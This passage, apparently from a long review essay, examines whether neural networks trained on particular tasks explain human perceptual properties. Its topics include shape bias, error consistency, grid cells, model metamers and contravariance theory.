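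On this benchmark, less detail alone produces almost all the advantage that researchers had credited to generative training. This does not quite prove that less detail explains Imagen's own scores, because Wolff and colleagues did not test Imagen with sharper images. But those scores no longer give much reason to think that human vision is generative.

Wolff and colleagues think blurring helps because the people in the benchmark did not see the fine detail either. Contrast sensitivity depends on viewing time as well as stripe width, and in a brief glimpse people are relatively better at seeing broad patterns. Using older measurements, the researchers calculated the human sensitivity curve for a viewing time of a fifth of a second. The blur that best approximated this curve was about as strong as the blur that gave the highest error consistency. Filtering the images with the human curve itself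 gave an error consistency of 0.365, about the same as the best blur. They also used gradient descent to search for the filter that maximised error consistency. The resulting filter mainly kept coarse patterns and scored 0.38, though they trained and tested it on the same images.

Blurring may have raised error consistency partly because it lowered the network's accuracy to the human level. Two observers with very different accuracies can't make all the same mistakes, so any handicap might have this effect. But accuracy doesn't seem to explain all of the improvement, because Imagen was already about as accurate as people and still had lower error consistency than the blurred OpenCLIP. Removing coarse patterns instead of fine ones also made the network much less accurate, but its error consistency was low.

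Much of the apparent difference between people and networks may therefore have arisen because the networks received sharper pictures than the human visual system could use. The finding covers only brief glimpses. With more time, people see finer detail, move their eyes and make fewer mistakes, and Wolff and colleagues did not test whether blurring would still help then.

### A dial between naming and generating

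Generative training could still have an effect of its own. To find out, researchers have to change the objective and keep everything else the same, as Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, did. For each type of training data, they trained 11 networks of the same design to maximise

*L* = (1 − α) *L*_D + α *c* *L*_G.

Here *L*_D is higher when the network gives the correct name a high probability, and *L*_G is higher when it gives real images a high probability. The factor *c* keeps the two on a similar scale. The networks ranged from α = 0 (ordinary training to name objects) to α = 1 (purely generative training).

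A single network can do both jobs because it gives every image a score *s* for each label. The probability of a label depends on its share of the total, and the probability of the image depends on the total itself:

*p*(label | image) = exp(*s*) / Σ exp(*s*), and *p*(image) is proportional to Σ exp(*s*).

Suppose a network's scores for "cat" and "dog" are 2 and 0 for one image, and 5 and 3 for another. Both images get a probability of 0.88 for "cat", because that probability depends only on the difference between the scores. But the sum of the exponentials of the scores is 20 times larger for the second image, which makes that image 20 times more probable under the network. Training to name objects does not constrain this sum. Generative training raises it for real images and lowers it for images that the network has produced.

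Chang Ortega and colleagues compared the networks with people on six tests, and an intermediate value of α always gave the best match. The best value was about 0.3 for which parts of an image matter for recognising the object, about 0.8 for how much people disagree about ambiguous pictures, and 0.5 or 0.6 for most of the other tests. Shape bias rose steadily with α, to nearly 0.7 in the best mixed networks.

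These networks all received the same images in the same detail, so differences in blur can't explain the rise. Generative training seems to favour shape, although Imagen's scores don't show it. The researchers suggest that a network can often name an object from a patch of texture, whereas an image is only probable if its parts fit together. They supported this by gradually altering the pictures with conflicting shape and texture to make them more probable according to each network. Networks with α of 0.3 or more then chose the shape more often, without any further training.

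The results of the six tests are weaker evidence against purely generative training than they seem. At α = 1, the network isn't trained to name images, so its answers about shape and texture are meaningless and it had little chance of doing best on any test that depends on naming. The gloss test was fairer because the researchers fitted a new read-out to the purely generative network. That network still matched people less well than the one trained only with labels, and the network with α = 0.5 did best.

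This also affects how we interpret the gloss results, because Storrs and colleagues' unsupervised and supervised networks had different architectures. The best mixed network did better than either of them. Some of the unsupervised networks' advantage may therefore come from their architecture, at least for the 50 surfaces in this comparison. Chang Ortega and colleagues did not repeat the harder test with deepening bumps.

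### Growing up with poor eyesight

If a trained network becomes more human-like when it receives less detail, reducing detail during training might also matter. Babies see only coarse, high-contrast patterns, and their eyesight takes years to reach adult levels.

Avberšek, Zeman and Op de Beeck (2021), in *Training for object recognition with increasing spatial frequency*, trained a network on ImageNet photographs that went from very blurred to sharp in five stages. At first, each stage replaced the one before, and the network's accuracy on the most blurred images fell to zero as soon as the second began. When the researchers kept some blurred images in every later stage, the network named 32 per cent of the most blurred images correctly, compared with 0 per cent after ordinary training, but its accuracy on sharp images dropped from 60 to 51 per cent. They found no difference in how the networks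 represented the similarities between sharp images, so what the network had learned about coping with blur did not carry over to them.

Lu and colleagues had more success by imitating the development of human vision more completely. They collected measurements of how sharpness, contrast sensitivity and colour vision develop from birth to age 25, and degraded the training images to match. In one version, each pass through the training images stood for two months of life. They always tested the networks on undegraded images, so any change had to come from what the networks had learned.

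With 1.5 million training images, ordinary training gave a shape bias of 0.34 and an accuracy of 63 per cent. One version of the developmental training gave a shape bias of 0.70 and slightly higher accuracy (65 per cent). A second gave 0.83, with accuracy about four points lower than ordinary training. A third, designed to favour shape, reached 0.90. Lu and colleagues chose these versions from many settings, partly for their shape bias, so the highest figure wasn't a prediction based on infant development. But the doubling of shape bias without any loss of accuracy is harder to dismiss as a product of tuning, and shape bias also increased greatly in eight other architectures.

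To see what mattered, the researchers trained networks with only some of the three limits:

| Limits that ease with age | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| None | 0.34 |
| Sharpness | 0.41 |
| Sharpness and colour | 0.44 |
| Contrast | 0.73 |
| All three | 0.85 |

Contrast had a much larger effect than blur, which earlier studies had concentrated on. Young infants cannot see faint patterns, and Lu and colleagues imitated this by removing the weaker components of each image. This leaves mostly the outline and overall structure of objects, because much of their texture is faint. Blurring, however, can leave coarse texture in the image.

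The order also mattered. When the researchers used the same levels of degradation in random order, the network chose shape less often, so the effect does not come only from a greater variety of images. This fits evidence that children born with cataracts can have lasting trouble recognising how the parts of an image are arranged, even after surgery. Lu and colleagues suggest that these children missed part of the usual slow development.

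The training also helped with a different test of shape, in which the layout of a landscape or other scene forms a hidden object. The network with the strongest shape bias recognised 36 per cent of these objects, compared with 9 per cent after ordinary training and 21 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best of the large multimodal models in the comparison.

Networks trained this way do not necessarily make the same errors as people, since ViT-22B has nearly as much shape bias but low error consistency. Wolff and colleagues report that earlier networks trained on blurred images stayed well below 0.2 in error consistency. They suggest that training on blurred images may make a network less sensitive to blur, which changes its errors. Blurring the test images limits the information a network can use, as a brief glimpse does for people, but training on blurred images can teach the network to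 overcome that limit.

### Eight categories instead of a thousand

Another proposal changes the labels and leaves the images alone. Young children distinguish animals from objects long before they can tell one breed of dog from another, whereas ImageNet training demands 1,000 distinctions from the start. Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, trained networks to make far fewer. They produced the broad categories as follows:

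1. They passed every training image through an existing network, such as CLIP, and found the direction in which its activity varied most. For CLIP, this direction separated natural objects from manufactured ones.
2. They split the images into two equal groups at the median of this direction.
3. They split the images again at the median of the direction with the next most variation, which gave four groups, and continued in the same way to get 8, 16, 32 or 64.
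4. They trained new networks from scratch to say which group an image belonged to.

With eight groups, each label carries at most 3 bits of information, compared with almost 10 bits for 1,000 categories.

Mehta and Bonner used representational similarity analysis, rather than shape bias or error consistency, to compare each network's pattern of similarities between objects with people's. The human similarities, which cover 1,854 kinds of object, came from an existing collection of 4.7 million judgements in which more than 12,000 people saw three objects at a time and picked the odd one out.

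Networks trained on eight groups matched people better than networks trained on all 1,000 categories, and they matched the higher visual areas of the brain at least as well. Their advantage in matching human similarity judgements held for 82 per cent of the kinds of object and for three other architectures. It held even when the eight-group networks learned from only 10,000 images and the 1,000-category network from about a million. The eight-group networks also scored higher than every existing network in the comparison, including CLIP and DINOv3, though Mehta and Bonner did not test those differences for statistical significance.

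CLIP learned from a huge number of captions written by people, so using it to make the labels might itself explain the closer match to human judgements. To test this, the researchers defined eight categories by hand, using three distinctions: natural or artificial, small or large, and indoor or outdoor. Networks trained on these did slightly less well than those with labels from CLIP, but still matched human judgements better than the 1,000-category networks did. The content of the distinctions matters as well as their number. Networks trained on groups based on raw pixels matched the brain less well than an untrained network. When the categories came from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns in a hierarchy, networks trained on fewer than ten categories did not do better than those trained on 1,000.

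This seems to contradict the contravariance principle, which suggests that the harder task should produce a closer resemblance. But the test may favour broad categories. Anyone asked to pick the odd one out from a gorilla, a chimpanzee and an engine needs only to separate animals from machines. Mehta and Bonner found that the advantage held for every type of object, such as food and vehicles, but each object's score depended on its similarity to all the others, so differences between types could still account for most of the match. The researchers accept that telling a gorilla from a chimpanzee, as people can, requires learning more than eight categories.

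### Seeing an object from several places

The studies so far have mostly treated shape as the outline of an object in a single picture. People also perceive an object's three-dimensional form, and they learn about it by moving around and looking with two eyes. Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026), in *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, tested networks whose training is closer to this. The networks had learned to use several pictures of the same scene, taken from different places, to predict spatial facts such as the distance to each visible point and the position of each camera.

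The test shows three pictures, two of the same object from different angles and one of a different object, and the task is to pick out the different object. Some objects were familiar, such as chairs, and others were abstract forms that nobody had seen before. The best network, VGGT, had never trained on this task, so the researchers inferred its answers from its confidence. VGGT estimates how reliable its predictions of distance are, and it should be more confident when two pictures show the same object. The researchers gave it the pictures two at a time and took as its answer the picture that produced the lowest confidence when paired with the others.

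Scores run from 0 for guessing to 100 for perfect performance. VGGT scored 83 per cent and people 79 per cent, which was not a statistically significant difference. DINOv2, which learned from unrelated pictures, scored only 28.5 per cent. Since DINOv2 is also the first stage of VGGT, VGGT's ability must come from what it does with DINOv2's output. But VGGT processes two pictures together, while the researchers gave DINOv2 one picture at a time and compared the results. Part of the gap could come from this difference rather than the training task.

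VGGT also had difficulty with the same trials as people. Bonnen and colleagues sorted the trials into 30 groups by the network's confidence. People were right on 63 per cent of trials in the lowest-confidence group and 92.5 per cent in the highest. The researchers also identified the first of VGGT's 24 later layers at which the correct answer emerged and then stayed the same. For each additional layer VGGT needed, people took about 31 milliseconds longer to answer correctly.

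The correlations are high, at 0.83 for accuracy and 0.80 for reaction time, but they are based on averages over groups of trials, which hide much of the variation. When the researchers held the network's confidence constant, the correlation between layers and reaction time was only 0.16, though still statistically significant. They also acknowledge that the timing may match only because the same trials are hard for both people and the network. People look back and forth between the pictures, while VGGT processes them in a single pass.

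The result shows that a network can reach human accuracy on unfamiliar objects without any built-in knowledge of objects. It is less clear that learning from several views matters most. Three other networks with similar training did not reach the human level, so this kind of training is not sufficient alone. VGGT also learned from direct information about distance and camera position, which is more than a child gets from two eyes and a sense of movement.

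### More accurate than people, with different errors

By the summer of 2026, many networks could recognise shapes without texture more accurately than people. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested 45 models on 80 black silhouettes and compared their answers with those of ten people from Geirhos and colleagues' original experiments. The models ranged from older image encoders to versions of GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. 34 models named the silhouettes more accurately than the people did, but 30 of these had lower error consistency with people than people had with one another (0.49).

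Some of this shortfall is unavoidable, because very accurate observers make few mistakes to compare. The ten people were right 72 per cent of the time. Even if all of a model's errors fell on silhouettes that nobody recognised, the formula for κ would limit its error consistency as follows:

| Model's accuracy | Highest possible κ |
|---|---|
| 85 per cent | 0.62 |
| 90 per cent | 0.44 |
| 95 per cent | 0.24 |

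A model that names 90 per cent of the silhouettes correctly therefore can't reach the human error consistency of 0.49, however human-like its few errors are. Athreya and Malladi argue that error consistency can vary freely whatever a model's accuracy, which is true only up to this limit. The limit doesn't explain low error consistency in models that are only slightly more accurate than people. Four models, led by Claude Opus 4.6, were more accurate than people and reached or exceeded 0.49, while others with similar accuracy did not. The exact order of the models is uncertain because there were only 80 images.

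Three further tasks measured how the models group things by similarity: picking the odd one out of three colours, picking the odd one out of three objects, and counting the colours in a scatterplot. A model's rank on one task did not reliably predict its rank on another, with correlations between 0.15 and 0.62. Training seemed to affect which task a model did well on. Among the image encoders, those trained without labels came closest to people on colours, and those trained to match images with captions came closest on objects and silhouettes. DINOv2 was the most human-like encoder for colours and CLIP for objects, but neither stood out on the other task.

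## What a match between a network and a sense shows

Most of the models that outperform people at naming silhouettes agree with people less than people agree with one another. For pitch, by contrast, the networks that did the task better were more like people. The table compares these two cases with the other six.

| Property explained | Training task | Constraint built in | Rival tasks tried? | Retrained under altered conditions? | Better at the task, closer match? |
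|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina: centre-surround receptive fields | Transmitting images or naming objects | Noise and costly spikes, or a narrow layer | Yes; both tasks can work | Yes: noise, width, depth | Not tested |
| V1 and auditory nerve: shapes of filters | Sparse or independent coding | Few active units | Yes; prediction and object naming also give V1-like filters | Yes: other images and sounds | Yes, for prediction |
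| Contrast sensitivity curves | Removing blur and noise | The eye's blur and noise, few layers | Yes; others work, usually less well | Yes: depth, colour of light | No; deeper networks matched less |
| Pitch: reliance on low-numbered harmonics | Naming the fundamental frequency | A simulated ear | No | Yes: ears, sounds, noise | Yes, in four of five experiments |
| IT: responses to objects | Naming objects | Layers and convolution | Yes; contrastive learning did as well | Yes: other photographs | At first, then no further gain or a decline |
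| Faces: trouble identifying inverted ones | Identifying people | None specific to faces | Yes; they did not produce it | Yes: inverted faces, cars | Yes; the effect grew with practice |
| Gloss: bumpy surfaces look glossier | Summarising images without labels | A ten-number summary | Yes; labels gave a worse match | Yes: other shapes and lighting | No; equally accurate networks differed |
| Objects: shape over texture | Naming objects | An infant's limited vision | Yes; generating images also helped | Yes: one limit at a time | Often not |

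The inversion effect, people's difficulty recognizing upside-down faces, is the best-supported case. Networks trained on rival tasks did not show it, and changing what a network learned to tell apart could make upright faces the harder ones or produce the effect for cars. The case for IT is weaker, partly because its "responses to objects" are hardly a single property. Thompson (2021), in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, points out that an explanation concerns a particular phenomenon, not an object or a system. The inversion effect is one such phenomenon, but IT's responses to thousands of photographs include many, and a single score averages over them.

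The results for pitch and contrast sensitivity differ in the last column, which may be because the experiments measured different things. The pitch experiments tested each network on the task it was trained for, but with unusual tones, so a network that was bad at the task could hardly show an orderly human pattern. The contrast experiments measured how strongly each network responded to stripes on a plain background, a response that training never scored.

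How well the networks performed may also matter. The best pitch networks were about as accurate as a skilled listener. Nobody knows how well the human visual system removes blur and noise, so the deeper autoencoders may have been better at it than people are. The results for IT and silhouettes fit this idea, since the match stopped improving or got worse among networks near or above human accuracy. A network that lacks a human limitation can outperform people only by doing something they don't do. If this is right, a functional explanation predicts a closer match only until the network is about as good as the animal, and a decline beyond that point is only weak evidence against the explanation. Accuracy alone doesn't determine the match, though, since the two types of gloss network were almost equally accurate and made very different errors.

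### The argument in steps

In most of the eight cases, the argument from network to animal runs as follows:

1. Networks trained on task T develop property P.
2. Animals have property P.
3. So animals have P because they need to do T.

The conclusion doesn't follow by logic alone, because P could have other causes. How much the match supports it depends on how often P would turn up without T:

odds of T after seeing P = odds before × *p*(P | T) / *p*(P | some other cause).

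Suppose, with invented numbers, that T starts with a probability of 50 per cent and that 90 per cent of systems shaped by T have P. If 80 per cent of systems shaped by rival tasks also have P, finding it in an animal raises the probability of T to only 53 per cent. If just 5 per cent of them have it, the probability rises to 95 per cent. The column on rival tasks matters because the strength of the evidence for T depends on how often those tasks also produce P. The oriented filters of V1 are close to the first case, since nearly every objective produces them, and the inversion effect is closer to the second.

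Each step also needs something that a match alone does not supply:

- In the network, T must be responsible for P, and not some other choice the researcher made.
- The network and the animal must share P itself, and not just a score that different properties can produce.
- Animals must have been under pressure to do T, in evolution or during their lives.
- Few good solutions to T can lack P, or evolution might have found one of those instead.

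### Grid cells and hidden choices

The longest argument about whether the training task was responsible for a match concerns grid cells, which are not part of any sense. These neurons map an animal's surroundings and are found in the entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus. Each fires when the animal is at any of many places, which form a hexagonal lattice like the centres of the cells in a honeycomb. Grid cells come in a handful of groups called modules, and all the cells in a module have the same lattice, shifted by different amounts but never rotated.

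Grid cells probably serve path integration, in which an animal keeps track of its position by adding up its own movements. Some of the evidence for this does not depend on artificial networks. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) describes an experiment in mice in which removing one type of receptor disrupted grid cells but spared other cells that respond to place. The mice became worse at path integration.

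In 2018, Andrea Banino and colleagues trained a large network to navigate and reported that some of its units resembled grid cells. Christopher Cueva and Xue-Xin Wei found similar units in a simpler network the same year, although many of these fired in square lattices. Sceptics later objected that Banino's units were no more grid-like than smoothed noise. *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, by Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, later reported better, hexagonal lattices in networks trained on path integration with units that could not have negative activity.

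In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) trained many such networks with different settings. Almost all of them learned path integration, but almost none developed grid cells. The exceptions had a carefully chosen target for their output. Ila Fiete says in the MIT McGovern Institute's *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022) that grid cells usually fail to appear if researchers relax the requirements on that output, although the networks "still solve the path integration task".

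The target was the activity of simulated place cells, neurons that each fire at one place. A smooth bump, high at that place and falling off around it, describes real place cells fairly well. The successful networks had to reproduce a narrow bump minus a wider one, which has the same centre-surround shape as a receptive field in the retina. If the wide bump is twice as wide as the narrow one, the strength of each spatial frequency *k* in the two kinds of target is exp(−*k*²/2) and exp(−*k*²/2) − exp(−2*k*²):

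| Spatial frequency | Smooth bump | Narrow bump minus wide bump |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The second target favours waves of one middle frequency, so a network reproduces it best by representing position with such waves. When activity cannot be negative, the waves combine best in a hexagonal lattice. None of this involves movement, so the target produces hexagons even in a model that does no path integration.

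Sorscher and colleagues replied that grid cells appear reliably under the conditions their theory predicts and not under others. Schaeffer and colleagues answered with two rebuttals. Dorrell and Whittington do not consider the need for precise settings a fatal objection, because the brain could have those settings. They are more concerned about the shape of the training target, since nobody has observed place cells that fit it well, and many shapes that are more realistic produce no grid cells.

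In these models, the choice of target produces the hexagonal lattices, and the path integration task gives them a shared orientation. Without path integration, the special target gives lattices in two groups, rotated by 30 degrees relative to each other, which real grid cells do not show. Adding path integration aligns the lattices.

The shared orientation helps with path integration. If all the cells in a module have the same lattice, the active cell and the animal's next step determine which cell should fire next, wherever the animal is. The arrangement is inefficient for encoding position alone, because every cell in the module fires the same way at two places one lattice spacing apart. An efficient code for position that didn't have to support path integration would use place cells, each firing in one or several places.

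Dorrell and Whittington think the field now largely agrees that grid cells are an efficient code for position that also allows path integration, given low, non-negative firing rates. Schaeffer and colleagues have themselves since added further terms to the objective and trained networks that develop several modules. But no model of this kind yet reproduces all the main features of the real system. In some of the standard networks, units with striped firing patterns do the path integration, and the networks can still do it without their grid cells. The brain appears to use grid cells for path integration, so a network can develop the same kind of cells as the brain without using them for the same task.

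The original claim that navigation produces grid cells was too vague to be right or wrong, because it didn't specify what the network had to output or what activity its units could have. Those choices largely determined whether grid cells appeared. In some of the eight cases, training also mattered less than it first seemed to. An untrained copy of a denoising transformer responded to colour illusions as strongly as the trained one, and most of the apparent advantage of generative training came from using small input pictures.

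The format of a network's input can matter more than what the network learns. In *Pixels over Symbols*, Bai, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained networks to remember objects and judge whether they matched. Some networks received images. Others received symbols for each object's category, identity and position, a common shortcut in models of memory. The networks that received images came closer to people's responses in all 18 conditions. But when the researchers froze the memory weights of a network trained on symbols and gave it images, it came just as close, so the learned memory weights did not explain the human-like behaviour.

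Pitch is the least open to this objection of the eight cases, because the researchers kept the architecture fixed and changed the simulated ears or the sounds, but they could only test the choices they thought of.

### Predicting a brain without explaining it

Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, question whether networks resemble brains as closely as their high benchmark scores suggest. Most benchmarks use images that nobody has manipulated to test a hypothesis. Many features are correlated across such images, so a network can predict the brain's responses from features the brain does not use. Bowers and colleagues also point to many findings from psychology that the same networks fail to reproduce, and they want controlled experiments to decide between models.

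Grujičić and Illari, in *Using deep neural networks and similarity metrics to predict and control brain responses*, raise a related worry about mechanisms, which is that linear prediction can use any units that help, whether or not the network needs them to recognise anything. Two studies they discuss went further by intervening. Pouya Bashivan and colleagues used a network to design images that drove chosen sites in a monkey's V4 beyond their usual maximum. Sexton and Love replaced the activity of a network's layer with brain data and checked whether the network could still recognise objects. Grujičić and Illari think these studies advance prediction and control but don't yet explain the brain's responses, because they assign the same operations to different parts of the brain.

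The journal published many replies alongside the paper by Bowers and colleagues. Tal Golan and colleagues argued that networks are a language for stating hypotheses, so the failure of some networks does not refute the approach. Doerig and colleagues made a similar case, drawing on the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who held that a research programme has a core of assumptions that its members protect and a belt of hypotheses they test and replace. For example, when planets strayed from their predicted paths, astronomers kept Newton's laws and looked for an unseen planet. They gave up the laws only when that strategy stopped working. Networks are much more easily fooled than people by tiny, deliberate changes to an image, and on this view researchers can learn from that failure what the next network needs.

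Attributing a mismatch to the architecture or the images is a good defence of the research programme but a poor one of any particular functional explanation. If a mismatch never counts against an explanation for this reason, a match cannot count for much in its favour either, because the architecture or the images might have produced it. The defence works only if researchers go on to change the suspected factor and check whether it caused the mismatch.

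Bowers and colleagues' objection also applies to some of the eight cases much more than others. The evidence on pitch, faces and gloss comes mostly from controlled experiments of the kind they ask for, but the case for IT rests largely on predicting responses to photographs. For IT, Höfling and colleagues suggest separating two uses of a network. A network that predicts brain activity well can be a useful tool, but the claim that it computes what the brain computes needs further evidence, such as the right relationships between brain areas.

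Another complaint is that nobody understands the networks either, so one black box replaces another. Chirimuuta, in *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience*, argues that scientists give up understanding for predictive accuracy. In V1, for example, one short equation describes the neurons as filters for edges of different angles and widths, and anyone who knows it can work out what adding or removing a filter would do. A deep network predicts V1 better but has no such equation. Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, reply that knowing which demands shaped a system is also a way of understanding it. A functional explanation offers this kind of understanding even when nobody understands the network, provided the demands really did shape the system.

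### Blind spots that natural images don't reveal

Two systems can respond alike to every natural image but be insensitive to different changes. For example, a brain area might respond to feature *x*, and a network unit to the sum *x* + *y*. If *x* and *y* are always equal in photographs, half the unit's activity predicts the brain area's response perfectly. But changing a photograph from *x* = *y* = 0.4 to *x* = 0 and *y* = 0.8 leaves the unit's response at 0.8 and lowers the brain area's from 0.4 to 0.

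Jenelle Feather and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, searched for such changes systematically. They recorded the activity that a natural image or sound caused in one stage of a network. Then they started from noise and adjusted it by gradient descent until it caused the same activity. The result is a model metamer, and the later stages of the network respond to it as they do to the original. If people were insensitive to the same differences as the network, they would recognise the metamer too.

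People often could not recognise metamers made from the late stages of a network at all. This held in both vision and hearing, and for networks trained with or without labels. Changes to the networks made their metamers easier to recognise, but people still recognised them less well than the networks did. How well a network predicted brain responses was a poor guide to how recognisable its metamers were, so the usual benchmarks do not detect this difference.

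Other networks also tended to fail on the metamers that people could not recognise. Each network therefore seems to have its own insensitivities, beyond those its task requires. This makes the finding limited evidence against functional explanations, which claim only that a task accounts for what its good solutions have in common. It is stronger evidence against the claim that a trained network is a model of a whole sense. A match on one property, such as reliance on low-numbered harmonics, does not imply that the network matches human hearing in other ways.

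### By-products and accidents

Even if the network and the animal share P, and T caused it in the network, evolution could have given animals P for another reason, or for none. Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin made this point about biology in general in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979). A dome on rounded arches always leaves tapering spaces between the arches, called spandrels. In St Mark's in Venice, mosaics fill these spaces so well that they look designed for the purpose. Gould and Lewontin accused many biologists of treating every trait as an adaptation, and of inventing a new story whenever the old one failed.

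Training networks answers part of this charge because it makes some of the stories testable. It can also help explain by-products. Trouble with inverted faces and susceptibility to illusions are not useful, but results from these networks suggest that they are side effects of being good at something useful, much as a spandrel is a side effect of holding up a dome.

Some properties that a network wasn't trained to have may come from how it is built. For example, networks that recombine their inputs on a square grid keep some preference for vertical and horizontal edges even after training on rotated photographs. Animals are also limited by how they are built, but usually in different ways.

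Cao and Yamins accept that their approach assumes adaptation from the start, and call it "methodological adaptationism". They say the assumption would succeed if a task has only one good solution, or if its solutions all resemble each other, because a trained network should then resemble the brain. It would fail if a task has several quite different solutions, because evolution may have hit on one by accident and every descendant may have kept it. A trait that many species share can therefore look necessary when it is only inherited, and there would be no particular reason to expect a network trained on the task to match the brain.

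This makes the comparison between species in the retina case more valuable than the match in any one animal, although that comparison still lacks the recordings it needs. It also leaves open what training stands for in an animal. Cao and Yamins compare the choice of architecture to evolution and the setting of weights to learning during life. Psychologists disagree about how much of face perception comes from each, and a network that learns all its weights from photographs cannot settle the question.

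### Why hard tasks might leave few solutions

The remaining requirement is that few solutions lack P. The contravariance principle, that harder tasks have fewer solutions, is an argument for this. Cao and Yamins define task A as harder than task B if every solution to A also solves B, which makes the principle true by definition, as they admit.

A task can narrow down which rule a system follows without determining how the system carries it out. For example, a system with two on-off inputs can receive four combinations of inputs, and there are 16 possible rules for which combinations switch its output on. A task that fixes the right answer for one combination leaves 8 rules, fixing two leaves 4, and fixing all four leaves only one. But there may be many ways to carry out that one rule. To report that exactly one of A and B is on, a system can check for "A without B" and for "B without A",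 or it can check for "at least one" and rule out "both". The behaviour is identical, but the parts inside respond to different things. Comparisons with the brain need internal similarity, which following the same rule does not guarantee.

Cao and Yamins argue that it would be close to a miracle if networks trained only on labelled photographs could predict neurons in V1, V4 and IT without sharing something important with them. When they wrote, the controls supported this, because untrained networks and the wrong layers predicted the neurons less well. But the argument depends on prediction being hard. Later results from Höfling and colleagues suggest that linear prediction is easier than it seemed, at least for brain scans, which makes success at it less surprising.

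### What the theorems assume

Yamins and Nayebi (2026) formalize the principle in *Contravariance Theory*. They distinguish two degrees of similarity between networks that solve the same task. Under weak alignment, weighted sums of one network's activities, plus constants, reproduce the other's. Under strong alignment, the units match one to one, apart from a change of scale.

Their first result is that weak alignment in two successive layers forces strong alignment in the earlier one, for every unit that the task really uses. A unit that replaces negative sums with zero counts as used if some inputs switch it on, others switch it off, and the next layer depends on it. Let *d* be the number of units in the layer and *m* the smallest number of used units with which a network of that design can do the task. Then

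share of units that match one to one ≥ *m*/*d*.

If a task needs at least 80 of a layer's 100 units, at least 80 per cent of the layer's units must have a counterpart. The number *m* measures how hard the task is.

The reason lies in the step that replaces negative sums with zero. Take again the brain with one neuron for faces (*f*) and one for places (*p*), and the network whose two units give their sum and their difference. Before the negative values go, weighted sums convert one pair into the other perfectly. Afterwards they don't:

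| *f*, *p* | Sum unit | Difference unit | Face neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

To fit the last three rows, the constant and the weight on each unit must be zero, so no weighted sum can also give the 1 in the first row. Two systems whose units differ in this way can agree in one layer but not in the next, so agreement in both layers shows that two systems' units match.

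The second result is that if two networks without redundant units agree in a late layer, they also agree in the earlier layers, so there is no need to check every layer. Exceptions exist, but they require special combinations of weights that have no chance of being picked at random. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that networks without redundancy will probably inevitably converge with brains if the tasks are hard enough.

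They also prove a version for imperfect agreement, which needs one more condition, that no layer squashes differences between its inputs to nothing. If *e* is the error in the late layer, and *L* limits how much the error can grow with each step back, the share of units that match with accuracy θ is at least

1 − *e*² · (product of the *L*² values) / ((1 − θ)² *d*).

With *e* = 0.1, θ = 0.9, 100 units and *L* = 2 at every step, the formula guarantees 96 per cent one layer back, 84 per cent two layers back and 36 per cent three layers back. Four layers back, it gives a negative number, so it guarantees nothing. Yamins and Nayebi have not calculated the true values of *L* for standard networks, so it is unknown whether the guarantee reaches from IT back to V1.

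None of the eight cases clearly meets the conditions. Networks and brains are far from matching exactly, and even networks that do well on linear prediction have individual components that match the brain's only modestly. Nobody has measured *m* for a brain area, or shown that brains lack redundant units. Yamins and Nayebi speculate that evolution would favour leaving such units out to save energy. Barlow came to doubt this kind of economy in areas beyond the optic nerve, where noise may make extra neurons worth the energy they use. The theorems also leave out noise inside the network. The retina models with a narrow output layer probably come closest to having no redundant units. The deeper autoencoders in the contrast study probably had many, which could be why they found solutions unlike ours.

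Yamins and Nayebi also argue that the choice of similarity measure is largely unimportant, because under their conditions the measures should lead to the same conclusion. They make an exception for similarity analysis, where copying a unit several times changes the score without changing what the network can do. In practice, linear prediction and the other measures often rank networks differently. Either the conditions do not hold or the recordings sample the brain unevenly, and current data do not show which.

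The theorems also run in the opposite direction from the argument they are meant to support. They show that two systems that do the same task are alike inside. In the eight cases, researchers find a likeness and infer that the task was the same. That inference requires different tasks to lead to different solutions, which the theorems do not show. Yamins and Nayebi themselves discuss evidence that networks trained on quite different tasks, such as vision and text, become somewhat alike because they learn about the same world. Researchers can rule out this explanation for a match only by trying rival tasks.

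A harder task does not always bring a network closer to people, as the networks trained on only eight broad categories showed. This is consistent with contravariance, because a harder task has fewer solutions, but those may not include the human one. ImageNet training, for example, requires a network to distinguish breeds of dog that most people can't tell apart.
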